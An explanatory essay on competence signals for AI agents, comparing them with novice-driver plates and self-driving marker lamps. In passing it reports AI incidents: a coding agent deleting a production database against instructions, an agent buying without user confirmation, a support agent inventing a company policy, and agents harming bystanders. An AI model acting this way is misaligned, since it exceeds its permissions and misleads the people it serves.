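# Should AI agents signal their competence to the people around them?

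## What would it mean for an AI agent to signal its competence?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps and acts on the world, for example by sending messages, changing records or driving a car. A competence signal is any message, from the agent or about it, that indicates to other people how well it is likely to perform. Humans often send such signals about themselves, as when a trainee wears a badge or a plumber admits to never having seen this kind of boiler before. Few AI agents come with comparable signals, although many of the people who deal with them did not choose to.

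Suppose a shop puts an agent in charge of refunds, and a customer sends back her boots because a sole came off after three weeks. The agent reads her message, looks up the order, applies the shop's rules and replies that the return window has closed, so she won't get a refund. The shop chose the agent and can read its logs, but the customer sees only a message in fluent, polite English, which would look the same if the agent had misread the order date.

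She would probably want to know first whether a person wrote it, then whether this system tends to get claims like hers right and whether there was any doubt about hers in particular. She would also want to know whom to write to if she disagrees. That has nothing to do with competence, but the rest is not much use to her without it.

### What a signal can say

Her questions call for different signals. A *status signal* shows that an automated system is acting, but not how well. Examples include the line "this reply comes from an automated system" and the blue-green marker lamp on some self-driving cars. A *track-record signal* gives measured past performance or experience on a class of tasks. For example, it might state that the system decided 4,000 claims about faulty footwear last year and that staff later overturned 3% of them. The plate on a novice driver's car is a very crude track-record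 signal, since it shows only that the driver has little experience. A *confidence signal* gives the chance of success for one particular answer or action, such as a 70% chance that the refusal of her refund is correct.

The EU's AI Act has required the status signal since 2 August 2026, obliging providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that, under the official guidance, an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts, and that calling it an "assistant" is not enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page lists helping people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI" as one of the reasons. This seems a lot to expect of a status signal. Knowing that software wrote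 the refusal does not tell the customer whether the software is right 60% or 99% of the time, so she has to fall back on what she already thinks of AI in general.

A Canadian case shows the gap. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page to which the chatbot's own answer linked, ruled out claims after travel. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, both sides implicitly agreed that no employee had been on the other end of the chat. So Moffatt seems to have known the status of the thing that was answering. What Moffatt could not know, the tribunal found,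 was that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. (This chatbot only answered questions. An agent in its place could have granted or refused the refund itself.)

### Who receives it

The *user* is the person who gave the agent its task. A *bystander* is anyone else whom the agent's actions affect. At the refund desk, the shop is the user and the customer is a bystander, even though the agent writes to her.

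Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists usually consider two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective, while the law of agency (the law on people who act for others) considers three: the principal, the agent and the third party who does business with them. Much of that law depends on what the third party knows. For example, a seller needs to judge whether the buyer behind an agent can pay, so a human agent who conceals that there is a buyer may have to honour the deal personally.

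A human agent's skill hardly matters under these rules. Third parties could accept this because they can sue an agent who exceeds their authority for the loss, which saves them from having to check that authority beforehand. Riedl and Desai note that a software agent faces no such penalty. The customer with the boots has to seek a remedy from the shop instead, which told the agent how to treat her claim.

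The same signal can be valuable to one of these audiences and useless to the other. A status signal informs the customer but is useless to the shop, which installed the agent. A track record may help only the shop. If the shop learns that its agent handles 97% of claims successfully, it can decide whether to keep the agent and which claims to pass to staff, but the customer cannot pick a different agent. She may also disagree with the shop about what counts as a success. If the shop counts every claim that closes without staff time, its successes will include customers who give up after a wrong refusal. If the agent reported that it was 55% confident in refusing her claim, she could use that figure, provided that someone would hear an appeal. A manager with thousands of claims a week will not read such figures one by one, but the shop could send every decision below 80% confidence to staff.

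Some people affected by an agent never receive a message from it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents by how the interaction between agents and people broke down. In one, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking software removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. In another, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, and the people who lost access had never dealt with Kiro. These cases show that a label in a chat window can miss the person who most needs it, but not how common such harm is, because incidents that reach a public database are not a fair sample. To help the gym member, a signal would have had to reach whoever ran the booking system.

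### When stated confidence is informative

People want a confidence signal to have two properties that are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so 80% of the things an agent calls 80% likely should happen. *Discrimination* is how reliably the signal is higher for successes than for failures.

Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 claims, states 90% confidence every time, and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its signal can't help anyone find the 100 customers who got a wrong decision, because every customer's message gives the same 90%. Suppose another agent also gets 900 right, but states 99% confidence in 800 of its decisions and 54% in the other 200. If it is also perfectly calibrated, 8 of the confident decisions and 92 of the doubtful ones are wrong. Staff who recheck only the 200 doubtful claims will review 92 of the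 100 mistakes. The two agents are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only the second gives people a reason to treat some decisions differently from others.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point using a constant confidence of 60%. In practice, they conclude, a model that hedges every answer to the same degree gives no signal about any of them. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" has this defect because, though true, it applies equally to every message it appears under.

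The difference matters more as people check less of an agent's work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. An assistant's user reviews its output before acting on it, while the refund agent's letter goes to the customer without review.

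People *overtrust* a system when they rely on it more than its performance warrants, and *undertrust* it when they rely on it less. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people who overtrust accept errors uncritically, while people who undertrust lose the benefit of a system that works. A customer who accepts a wrong refusal because it sounded official has overtrusted the agent. If she contests every decision from an agent that is nearly always right, she undertrusts it and wastes her time and the shop's. With the agent that always gives 90%, customers as a group can hardly avoid one or the other. If they all accept, 100 wrong decisions stand, and if they all appeal, 900 appeals are pointless.

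### The case for signalling

The argument for competence signals is that people can adjust only to what they can see. The customer can protect herself by looking up the returns policy, asking for a human or appealing, but each takes effort, so she needs some idea of when the effort is worth it. The design studio Projects by IF recommends "showing competence" as an interface pattern for roughly these reasons, and illustrates it with a message that a process is new to the system and could take up to 20 minutes.

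AI agents make plenty of mistakes that people could adjust to. Rabanser and colleagues begin with three failures by systems that had looked capable in internal assessments. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, against instructions. OpenAI's Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser, bought something without its user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. When the same researchers tested 15 models in simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all of them, but the newest models, from 2026, broke the rules much less often than older ones.

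Wang and colleagues describe an incident with the support agent of Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. The agent replied to customers under the name "Sam" and attributed a login bug to a company policy that did not exist. Customers took the answer for an official statement, complained in public and, according to reports, cancelled subscriptions. With a status signal, they would have known that Sam was not a member of staff. To know that this answer was shaky, they would have needed a confidence signal that dropped when the agent made something up.

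Signals of any kind were scarce at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI. Platforms that sell agents to businesses generally left disclosure to the business. Track records were also hard to find, with no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. The index predates the European duty, so disclosure may have become more common since, but the duty does not cover track records.

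Making the shop pay for its agent's mistakes, as Air Canada had to, helps customers, but they still need a signal of the agent's competence. Moffatt had noticed the error, kept a screenshot and pursued his claim for fifteen months. A customer who believes a wrong refusal makes no claim, so the shop never hears about the mistake.

### Four doubts

An agent's estimate of its own reliability may be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models put their confidence at 88% on average but were right 79% of the time. Their confidence stayed just as high on tasks they did worse at, which is more worrying because those are the tasks where a warning would be useful.

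People can misread even an accurate signal. A customer may take 90% to mean "certain", or take any admission of doubt as proof that the system is useless. The tone of a reply may also influence her more than the number attached to it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language-based agents can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of any demonstrated competence. Projects by IF recommends the pattern but warns that stated confidence can create false certainty and shift responsibility onto people who are in no position to carry it. The tribunal in Moffatt's case raised a similar concern when it asked why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another.

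Other people would understand the signal and use it against the agent. Wang and colleagues recount how customers of an office vending business, run by a Claude agent from the AI company Anthropic, talked the agent into price cuts and giveaways over three weeks until the business went broke. Those customers had to find the agent's weakness by trying, but a refund agent that said it was new to electronics claims, or only 55% sure of a decision, would reveal its weakness to a dishonest claimant directly.

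Finally, the sender may lie, or may mislead without lying. The shop saves money whenever a customer accepts a refusal, so it has a motive to make refusals look more certain than they are. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that selective disclosure can change what people decide even when every disclosed fact is true. Under every letter, the shop could print its agent's record on simple returns, where the agent does well, but leave out how often staff overturn its decisions on faulty goods. The customer with the boots would have no way to know about the omission.

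## Does marking novice drivers make the roads safer?

Drivers cannot see how skilled the strangers around them are. Many countries therefore require novices to put a plate or sticker on the car, and researchers have measured what happened to crashes in New Jersey after the state began requiring stickers.

### Plates, decals and staged licences

In Britain, a learner must display a red L (or, in Wales, a red D) on a white plate at both ends of the car. Aviva's *L and P plates explained* says that a driver can receive up to six penalty points for a missing plate. Green P plates are optional for newly qualified drivers. Northern Ireland requires a mark after the test as well. People who pass under its new scheme must display a blue R plate for two years, according to nidirect's *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026).

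New Jersey's mark is much smaller: a red reflective decal, 1.5 inches by 1 inch, attached to each number plate with something like Velcro. Since 1 May 2010, everyone aged 16 to 20 who drives on a learner's permit or a probationary licence has had to display it. The decals cost $4 a pair and the fine for driving without them is $100, according to the Center for Injury Research and Prevention's *Boost Your State GDL* (2017).

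In both New Jersey and Northern Ireland, the mark is part of *graduated licensing*, a scheme that gives new drivers more freedom in stages. Learners drive only with a supervisor in the car. Once they pass the test they can drive alone, but for a while they face limits on the riskiest trips, usually those late at night or with a carload of friends. *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health in Northern Ireland* reports that New Zealand started the first full scheme in 1987, and credits such schemes with reducing deaths and serious injuries among young drivers in many places.

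Northern Ireland's scheme began on 1 October 2026. For six months after passing the test, a driver under 24 may carry no more than one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 pm and 6 am, with exceptions for close family and trips with an experienced driver in the front seat. New Jersey's limits are tighter. Probationary drivers, who have passed the test but do not yet hold a full licence, may not drive between 11 pm and 5 am, carry more than one passenger or use a phone.

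A mark could prevent crashes in two ways. Other drivers might notice it and make room, which is how a competence signal is supposed to work. Or police might use it to enforce the limits on novice drivers, since an officer at midnight can't tell by sight whether a young driver is a 19-year-old on a probationary licence or a 22-year-old on a full one. New Jersey's legislators meant the state's decal mainly to help the police. The epidemiologist Allison Curry said in WHYY's *Study: 'Red decal' for young N.J. drivers has lowered accident rates* that "without the decal, police really don't have a way" to tell which teenagers the limits apply to.

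### What happened in New Jersey

*Graduated driver licensing decal law* (Curry et al., 2013) was the first evaluation of the law. The researchers linked the state's licence and crash records to identify who held a probationary licence, and which of those drivers crashed, in each month from January 2008 to May 2011. They then compared the two years before the law with the year after it, adjusting for gender, season and the overall trend. The crash rate was 9% lower after the law (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%), and police issued 14% more citations for breaking the limits on new drivers. The researchers estimated that the decals prevented 1,624 drivers from crashing.

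The follow-up, *Long-term changes in crash rates* (2015), covers January 2006 to June 2012. Over the two years after the law, the adjusted crash rate was 9.5% lower than over the four years before. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, gives the unadjusted figures. Before the law, 142.6 of every 10,000 probationary drivers crashed each month, or about one in 70. Afterwards, 126.5 did, or about one in 79.

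For learners, however, *Association between New Jersey's Graduated Driver Licensing decal provision and crash rates* (2015) found no change in crashes or citations. There was probably little to improve, because learners drive with an adult in the next seat and rarely crash. Police were also citing only two in every 10,000 learners each month, both before and after the decal law.

### How much of the fall was due to the decals?

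These are before-and-after comparisons in one state, so the effects of the decals could be confused with those of anything else that changed around May 2010. In the longer study, Curry and colleagues adjusted for petrol prices and for the crash rates of drivers aged 21 to 24, who did not need a decal. So a recession that kept all young people off the road would not be mistaken for an effect of the decals, but a change that affected only teenagers would be. For example, the law caused a public row, which may have made some parents stricter about their teenagers' driving, whether or not they bought a decal.

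Crashes among probationary drivers were also already falling by 1.8% a year. The midpoint of the "after" period is about three and a half years later than the midpoint of the "before" period, so this trend alone would reduce crashes by about 6%. The adjustment for older drivers removes only the part of the decline that both groups shared, so 9.5% may overstate the decals' effect.

Two other figures from the same team suggest a real but smaller effect. The crash rate was falling by 1.8% a year before the law and by 7.9% a year after it, a change the old trend can't explain. The team also estimated that 3,197 drivers avoided a crash over the two years. New Jersey had about 170,000 probationary drivers at any time, so at the rate given above they would have had more than 50,000 crashes in that period. By this rough calculation, the decals prevented between 5% and 6% of crashes.

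Even this is a large effect for a decal that many drivers didn't display. When the law took effect, the state had sold 59,537 pairs, while at least 250,000 drivers needed them, according to Insurance Journal's *Few New Jersey Teens Comply with Driver Decal Law* (2010). More drivers used the decal later, but in a 2012 survey only just over half of probationary drivers said they used it always or sometimes, including 40% who said "always". If half displayed it and only they crashed less often, their crash rate must have fallen by 11% or 12% to lower the average by 6%, and by 19% to lower it by 9.5%. Either the decal is very effective for the drivers who display it, or the law also changed the behaviour of teenagers who drove without it.

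When the team published this work, at least six other American states had considered requiring decals but none had followed New Jersey, so there was no second state to compare. These crash studies all come from Curry's group, which now recommends decals to state legislators. That is no reason to doubt the group's numbers, but a result from another team in another state would add more than another paper from this group.

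### Why crashes might have fallen

If police enforcement explained the fall, fewer novices should have been breaking the limits after the law. *Young Driver Compliance With Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions* (Curry et al., 2018) tested this. Because it is hard to measure how many teenagers are normally out after midnight, the study looked only at the 20,593 probationary drivers who had been in a crash that was not their fault. Careless drivers hit others more or less by chance, so these drivers are roughly a random sample of the probationary drivers on the road.

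In that sample, 1.75% were breaking the night-time limit before the law and 1.71% after it, while 8.68% were breaking the passenger limit before and 8.31% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of these teenagers were already obeying the limits before the decals, so police had little to correct. Curry reports in the Center for Injury Research and Prevention's *Sharing the Science Behind GDL Decals* that the extra citations also came mostly in the first few months. Crashes with teenage passengers fell by 9% in the first year, but so did crashes of all kinds, as one would expect if teenagers were carrying friends as often as before.

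Other drivers making room for novices can hardly explain why some of the steepest falls were in crashes that involved only one vehicle. Collisions between vehicles fell by 8% in the first year. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *New Jersey's Graduated Driver Decals Linked to Fewer Crashes*, single-vehicle crashes fell by 13% a year among 18-year-olds and by nearly 17% a year among 19-year-olds, after four years with no significant decrease. Courtesy from other drivers might prevent a few of these, such as when a tailgater would have flustered a novice into driving off the road.

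A third explanation is that the decal changed how the novices themselves drove. A member of Curry's team suggests in the Center for Injury Research and Prevention's *Measuring the Effect of the NJ Decal Provision on GDL Compliance* that teenagers with a decal on the car may drive more carefully in general, or put away their phones and wear seat belts. The same article cites an Australian study in which a substantial share of young drivers reported being more careful when they displayed a mark. This explanation fits the crash data better than the other two, but nobody has tested it directly in New Jersey. If it is right, the decal worked mainly by making novices more careful, and much less by informing other drivers.

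### What other drivers do when they see a plate

A plate might even make other drivers behave worse. In *Following slower drivers*, Stephens and Groeger (2014) had people drive through a simulated residential area, where they repeatedly got stuck behind a slower vehicle. In one experiment, that vehicle was either a car with learner markings or a similar car without them. It sometimes slowed for a visible reason, such as another road user's actions, and sometimes for no apparent reason. Participants rated their anger from 1 to 5 as they drove, while the researchers recorded their heart rate, speed and how closely they followed.

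When another road user had caused the delay, people were angrier behind the learner than behind the unmarked car. They also followed the learner more closely, at a distance Stephens and Groeger call dangerously close. A second experiment compared an ambulance with a plain work van of the same size. People gave the ambulance more room, and they were less angry when it slowed for no apparent reason than when the van did. Stephens and Groeger conclude that drivers readily forgive high-status road users and readily blame low-status ones. The participants seem to have blamed the learner for the delay because of the L, even when they could see that somebody else had caused it.

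The experiment can't show how often this happens on real roads, because drivers in a simulator can't cause a real crash and the researchers had set out to make them angry. British drivers report kinder behaviour. For the AA's *Behaviours Around Learners* (2024), the polling company Yonder asked 11,272 members of the motoring organisation how they react to L-plates and P-plates.

| What AA members said they do | Behind an L-plate | Behind a P-plate |
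|---|---|---|
| Leave more space | 89% | 72% |
| Are more likely to give way | 67% | 45% |
| Are more likely to drive slower | 17% | 12% |
| Are more likely to overtake | 25% | 15% |
| Are more likely to change route to avoid the car | 18% | 6% |
| Get impatient | 14% | 7% |
| Are less likely to give way | 10% | 7% |
| Are more likely to tailgate | 2% | 1% |

People tend to flatter themselves in such polls, and few will admit to tailgating a learner. Still, both results may be accurate, because the AA asked people what they do in general, whereas Stephens and Groeger observed drivers in a simulator while they were being held up. A driver can leave a learner plenty of room on an open road, then get too close after the learner hesitates at a third junction.

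Every figure in the table is lower for P-plates than for L-plates. Drivers respond less to the milder signal, so they give P-plate drivers less extra space, but they also overtake them less and show less impatience. The sender of a competence signal may therefore not be able to get consideration without some irritation.

Plates may irritate other drivers more when they also mean that the car will be slow. In Northern Ireland, 49% of those polled said they were more likely to overtake a learner, about twice the figure for the whole sample. Learners and new drivers there could not legally exceed 45 mph at the time. New South Wales also has speed limits for novices, and NRMA's *Stop tailgating L and P plate drivers* reports that 41% of people surveyed there had felt frustrated behind a learner or provisional driver who was keeping to one. Northern Ireland's new scheme abolishes the 45 mph limit.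 If the low speed was what annoyed drivers there, they should become more patient with the plates over the next few years.

### Japan's legal duty

Britain's Highway Code only asks drivers to be "particularly patient" with learners and young drivers, while Japan has a rule backed by a penalty. Japan's Road Traffic Act (Japanese Law Translation's English version, as it stood after amendments in 2015) requires people who have held an ordinary car licence for less than a year to display a beginner mark on the front and rear of the car. Article 71 prohibits other drivers from driving alongside a marked car while it is moving, or changing lanes in front of it if that would leave its driver without a safe following distance, unless they have to do so to avoid a hazard.

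The same protection covers cars with several other marks, including those for learners, drivers aged 70 or over and drivers with certain disabilities, so other drivers have to remember only one rule for all of them.

It is unclear whether the rule prevents crashes. In their first paper on New Jersey, Curry and colleagues wrote that laws of this kind in other countries "have not been evaluated", although some are decades old. Japan's approach has an advantage in principle over a plate alone. A driver who sees an L has to decide how to respond, and the simulator participants decided badly. In Japan the law specifies the response, which gives even an annoyed driver a reason to keep away.

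### The cost of being marked

Many novices would rather not be marked. A survey by Marmalade, a British company that insures young drivers, found that only 30% of newly qualified drivers had used the voluntary P-plate. Nearly half of new drivers gave fear of victimisation by other drivers as a main reason for not using it, and 46% of instructors advised their pupils against it. The company was promoting a petition about dangerous driving around learners at the time, so its percentages deserve some caution. But if the true figure is anywhere near 30%, most new drivers in Britain have no plate to distinguish them from experienced ones, and other people can infer almost nothing from the absence of a P.

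In New Jersey, where a decal is compulsory, opponents predicted pointless traffic stops and warned that it would identify teenagers to predators. The second fear led legislators to attempt repeal. According to WHYY's *N.J.'s Supreme Court upholds Kyleigh's Law* (2012), a report by the state's attorney general found one incident in police records, in which a man with flashing lights on his car posed as an officer and stopped a 17-year-old girl whose car had a decal. Other incidents may have gone unreported, but this is still much less than opponents feared.

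Two young drivers challenged New Jersey's decal in court, arguing that it violated a federal law on drivers' privacy, treated them unequally and amounted to an unreasonable search. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected all three claims in *Trautmann v. Christie* (2012). The court found that the decal disclosed only that the driver was under 21 and held a permit or probationary licence. It held that an age group was not personal information under the federal law, and that young drivers could not expect to keep theirs private because anyone could guess it from their faces. It also held that reading a sticker on the outside of a car was not a search, and that police still needed a reasonable suspicion of an offence to stop a driver with a decal. The court left the question of whether the decals were wise or effective to the legislature.

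The decal passed the privacy test largely because it reveals little. A plate showing a driver's test score or number of near misses would be more useful to the driver behind, but much harder to defend on privacy grounds.

### What carries over to AI agents

A novice plate is a crude track-record signal, but it carries some information, since American drivers aged 16 to 19 are almost three times as likely to be in a fatal crash as drivers aged 20 and over. However, the plate is the same for every novice, careful or reckless, and it comes off on a fixed date however well the person drives. The refund agent could add an equivalent under each letter, such as a line stating that the system began deciding footwear claims three weeks ago. The customer with the boots would then know to read her letter more carefully than usual, but not whether her own refusal was one of the doubtful ones.

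A major advantage of the novice plate is that anyone with authority can easily check it. The state issues the licence and records the date, so an officer at the roadside can compare the driver's papers with the plate in a minute. An AI agent that handles refunds has no licence, and only the shop has a record of when it started work.

"New" is also harder to define for software. A shop may install an agent that has already decided a million claims for other retailers, or may replace the model overnight and keep the agent's name. British learners have to cover or remove their L-plates when somebody else drives the car, and a shop would need a similar rule for a change of model so that its notice doesn't describe a system it has replaced.

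Privacy is a much smaller obstacle for AI agents than for novice drivers. Young drivers in New Jersey had to argue about whether the state could reveal their age group to strangers, while a refund agent has no age group to reveal. The shop may want to keep its agent's record confidential, but the public can weigh that as a commercial interest.

If, as seems likely, decals reduced crashes because teenagers drove more carefully when others could identify them, a similar mark on an agent would not reproduce the benefit unless the shop behind it also became more careful. A manager who had to print "new to footwear claims" on every letter might well have staff check the refusals for the first few months, which would help the customer even if she never noticed the line.

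## What happens when self-driving cars are marked as such?

Some self-driving cars have a blue-green marker lamp to show that the driver isn't human. That driver may be better than most, whereas a driver with a novice plate is probably worse. In July 2026 China stopped carmakers from fitting such lamps to new cars, amid complaints that other drivers were taking advantage of the cars that had them. Three months later, American regulators proposed to allow the lamps.

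### What the lamp shows

The lamp is on while an automated driving system controls the car and turns off when a human has to pay attention again. Engineers and regulators call its colour turquoise, cyan or blue-green. Fuest, Feierle and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways*, give two reasons for choosing cyan: it is easy to see, and it has no established meaning on the road, where red already means braking and amber means turning.

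The idea of marking automated cars predates the choice of turquoise. Officials in Nevada were debating an external signal in 2011, according to the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*. In May 2019, the engineering body SAE International issued J3134, a voluntary recommended practice for the installation, performance and switching of the lamps. The latest revision is SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (December 2025). Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for turquoise lights on cars with its Drive Pilot system and tested them in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, as Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*.

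Drive Pilot is an automated driving system, so it does all the driving while it is engaged, and the person behind the wheel may look away from the road. Many more cars have only driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a human to keep watching. The two can look the same from outside, so a police officer who sees someone playing a video game in the driver's seat can't tell whether that person is breaking the law. A lamp that lights up when an automated driving system is engaged would let the officer tell.

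The lamp could also prevent misunderstandings. At a narrow stretch of road or a busy junction, drivers often decide who goes first with a glance or a wave. The German motoring club ADAC (2025) supports marker lamps because automated cars respond poorly or not at all to gestures, and a wave from the person in the driver's seat doesn't affect what the car does. Drivers who see the lamp would know not to rely on gestures.

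Automated cars can surprise the people behind them, too. They tend to stop fully at stop signs and slow for yellow lights, even where a human driver might not. In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) cite early indications that other drivers rear-end automated cars unusually often, perhaps for this reason. A rear lamp marking the car as automated might persuade drivers behind it to leave more room.

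For all of these purposes, people only need to know that a computer is driving. The lamp is only a status signal, but people who see it also draw different conclusions about how well the car will drive. Fuest and colleagues asked 38 people what they would do if they met an automated car in real traffic. About a quarter said they would drive more carefully, and 14% said they would keep a greater distance. Another 14% said they would follow the car's example because they thought it obeys the rules, while 6% said they would take more risks than usual because they thought it makes no mistakes.

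These differences may affect how people drive. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese field experiment in which ten drivers followed an automated car. Those who trusted the technology followed it more closely than they followed a human driver, while sceptics left a larger gap. Ten drivers are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that a status signal mostly leads people to act on opinions they already hold.

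### Who wants the cars marked?

*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,860 members of the British public at the end of 2021. Of these, 55% were uncomfortable with the idea of sharing the road with self-driving vehicles, and 86% agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself. In a companion survey of 1,890 Americans, 78% agreed that it must be clear.

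Tennant and colleagues also put the question to 80 people with a professional or personal interest in the technology, whom they loosely call experts, and only 46% agreed. The figure is a poor guide to opinion in the industry. Some of the 80 were the researchers' own contacts and others came from Reddit forums, almost 90% were men, and fewer than half were involved in developing the technology. But many of the 50 experts the team interviewed before designing the survey had also played down the importance of transparency and the difficulty of mixing self-driving vehicles with human road users.

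Jack Stilgoe, the project's leader, says in Space Daily's *UK public want self-driving cars to be labelled* (2022) that some developers worry labels would confuse drivers, pedestrians and cyclists or lead them to take advantage of the cars. In the survey, clear majorities of the experts expected other road users to cause problems for self-driving vehicles programmed to drive cautiously.

Public support for marking self-driving cars doesn't prove that the marks make anyone safer. In the study by Fuest and colleagues, 66% of participants wanted automated cars to be marked, although they had just driven behind marked and unmarked ones in a simulator and treated them alike. Their most common argument was that a mark would make it easier to judge what the car would do. People may also want to know what they are sharing the road with, whether or not it changes how they drive. They never agreed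 to take part in the deployment of a new technology, and a lamp at least lets them see when they are taking part.

### China's ban

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began fitting blue-green lights to its cars in 2022, and most other Chinese brands followed. The lights showed that driver assistance was in use, not automated driving, so the driver still had to watch the road.

In the showrooms of a Chinese shopping mall, Smith saw several vehicles, from more than one manufacturer, with turquoise lights beside the headlights, along the bumper or on the mirrors. None of them could drive itself. Smith warns that if any car can show a turquoise lamp without an automated system in control, nobody will be able to rely on the colour as a sign that a car is driving itself. A police officer who saw a driver asleep, for example, could not tell from the lamp whether the driver ought to be awake.

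Suppose 100 cars with lit lamps pass the officer, and only five of them are driving themselves. If the officer sees someone asleep in one of the cars, the lamp does little to excuse the sleeper, since 95 of the cars need an attentive driver. The officer will have to stop the car to check, even if it is one of the five. Carmakers that misuse the lamp therefore take away its benefit for those that use it properly. The problem is more dangerous for other drivers if they take the lamp to mean that the car can drive itself.

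China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology banned the lamps on new vehicles from 27 July 2026. The news became public two days later, when a blogger leaked it, according to Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026). The legal basis was a national standard, in effect since July 2020, that permits only white, red, yellow and amber for these lights, so the blue-green ones had never complied. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* reports that hundreds of thousands of cars already had them, and that the ministry still had to decide what to do about those cars.

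On the day of the leak, the state-affiliated China Automotive Standardization Research Institute published several objections to the lamps, though it did not directly confirm the ban. It said that carmakers had used the lights excessively and improperly, and that glare from them can distract other road users at night or interfere with their judgement. It also said that many manufacturers had built the blue lights into the turn lamps, so that a turn signal could glow blue, and that other drivers were more likely to cut in on cars with the lamps or follow them closely.

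Zeng Qinglin, the general manager of the car brand Yijing, wrote that drivers who see the blue light know the car is using an intelligent driving system and deliberately cut in front because they assume it will brake. The sudden braking then startles the person behind the wheel of the car with the light.

Regulators could deal with misuse by reserving the lamp for automated driving, and with glare by limiting its brightness. But if people cut in because they trust the car to brake, improving the lamp and the car might make matters worse. Yet this claim has the least evidence. Neither the institute's reported statement nor Zeng's post gave any figures, and nobody seems to have published data on it since. Anecdotes aren't enough to show this, because drivers often cut in on ordinary cars too. A study would need to compare how often drivers cut in on the same car, driven in the same way, with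 the lamp on and off.

China may not have finished with the idea. Potter reports that the country is studying ways to identify vehicles with higher levels of automation.

### Do other drivers take advantage?

Several experiments have made roughly the comparison that is missing from the Chinese debate, although with stickers and signs more often than lamps.

Soni and colleagues ran their experiment in July 2020, on a quiet, straight road near the Dutch town of Rozenburg. Eighteen men drove their own cars and repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. The Prius looked ordinary in some runs, while in others it had a "Self-driving" sticker on its side and a fake laser sensor on its roof, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see. The same professional drove the Prius in every run and tried to drive the same way each time.

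In each run, the participant waited at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. This gave his critical gap, the shortest gap he would accept. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometre and usually overtook it when it slowed.

The participants accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of the Prius when it looked automated. They also cut back in more closely after overtaking it. But they did not follow it any more closely or pass it with less room to the side. Soni and colleagues point out that the differences appeared only where the participant ended up in front of the Prius, which would then have to keep the distance safe, and not where the participants were responsible for the distance themselves. This is the pattern Zeng described, in which people rely on the other car to brake.

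Halfway through the automated runs, the researchers gave each participant a written note about the car. Some read that it was a very safe driver that could fully detect its surroundings and predict what others would do. The others read that it sometimes failed to detect things, which could lead to unsafe situations. After the favourable note, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. After the warning, the change from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds was not significant.

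The notes were in effect competence signals, and only the favourable one changed how people drove. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes warnings will make people careful. However, each group had only eight or nine people, and the group that received the favourable note had started with much longer gaps, which had more room to shrink. The participants also said they felt safe because they could see a human in the car who could take over.

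There are other reasons to be cautious about the main result. Most of the 18 participants worked in science, technology or engineering, and the researchers had shown them beforehand how to recognise the automated version. Lowering a hand is also much less frightening than pulling out.

A larger simulator study suggests that the effect of a mark depends on how the marked cars behave. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, had 95 people turn onto a main road at T-junctions where half the traffic was automated. The automated cars drove defensively for one group, aggressively for another, and in a mixture of the two styles for a third. Participants could recognise the automated cars in some drives but not in others. Everyone drove among the traffic before reaching the junctions, so they could see how it behaved.

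| Average critical gap at the junction | Defensive automated cars | Aggressive automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling out in front of a recognisable automated car | 6.15 seconds | 6.86 seconds |
| Automated cars not recognisable | 6.53 seconds | 6.31 seconds |

When people could recognise defensive cars, they accepted gaps about 0.4 seconds shorter than when they couldn't, which is a little over five metres at 50 km/h. When they could recognise aggressive cars, they left gaps about half a second longer. The difference in gaps between the two driving styles was clear when the cars were recognisable, but only just statistically significant when they were not.

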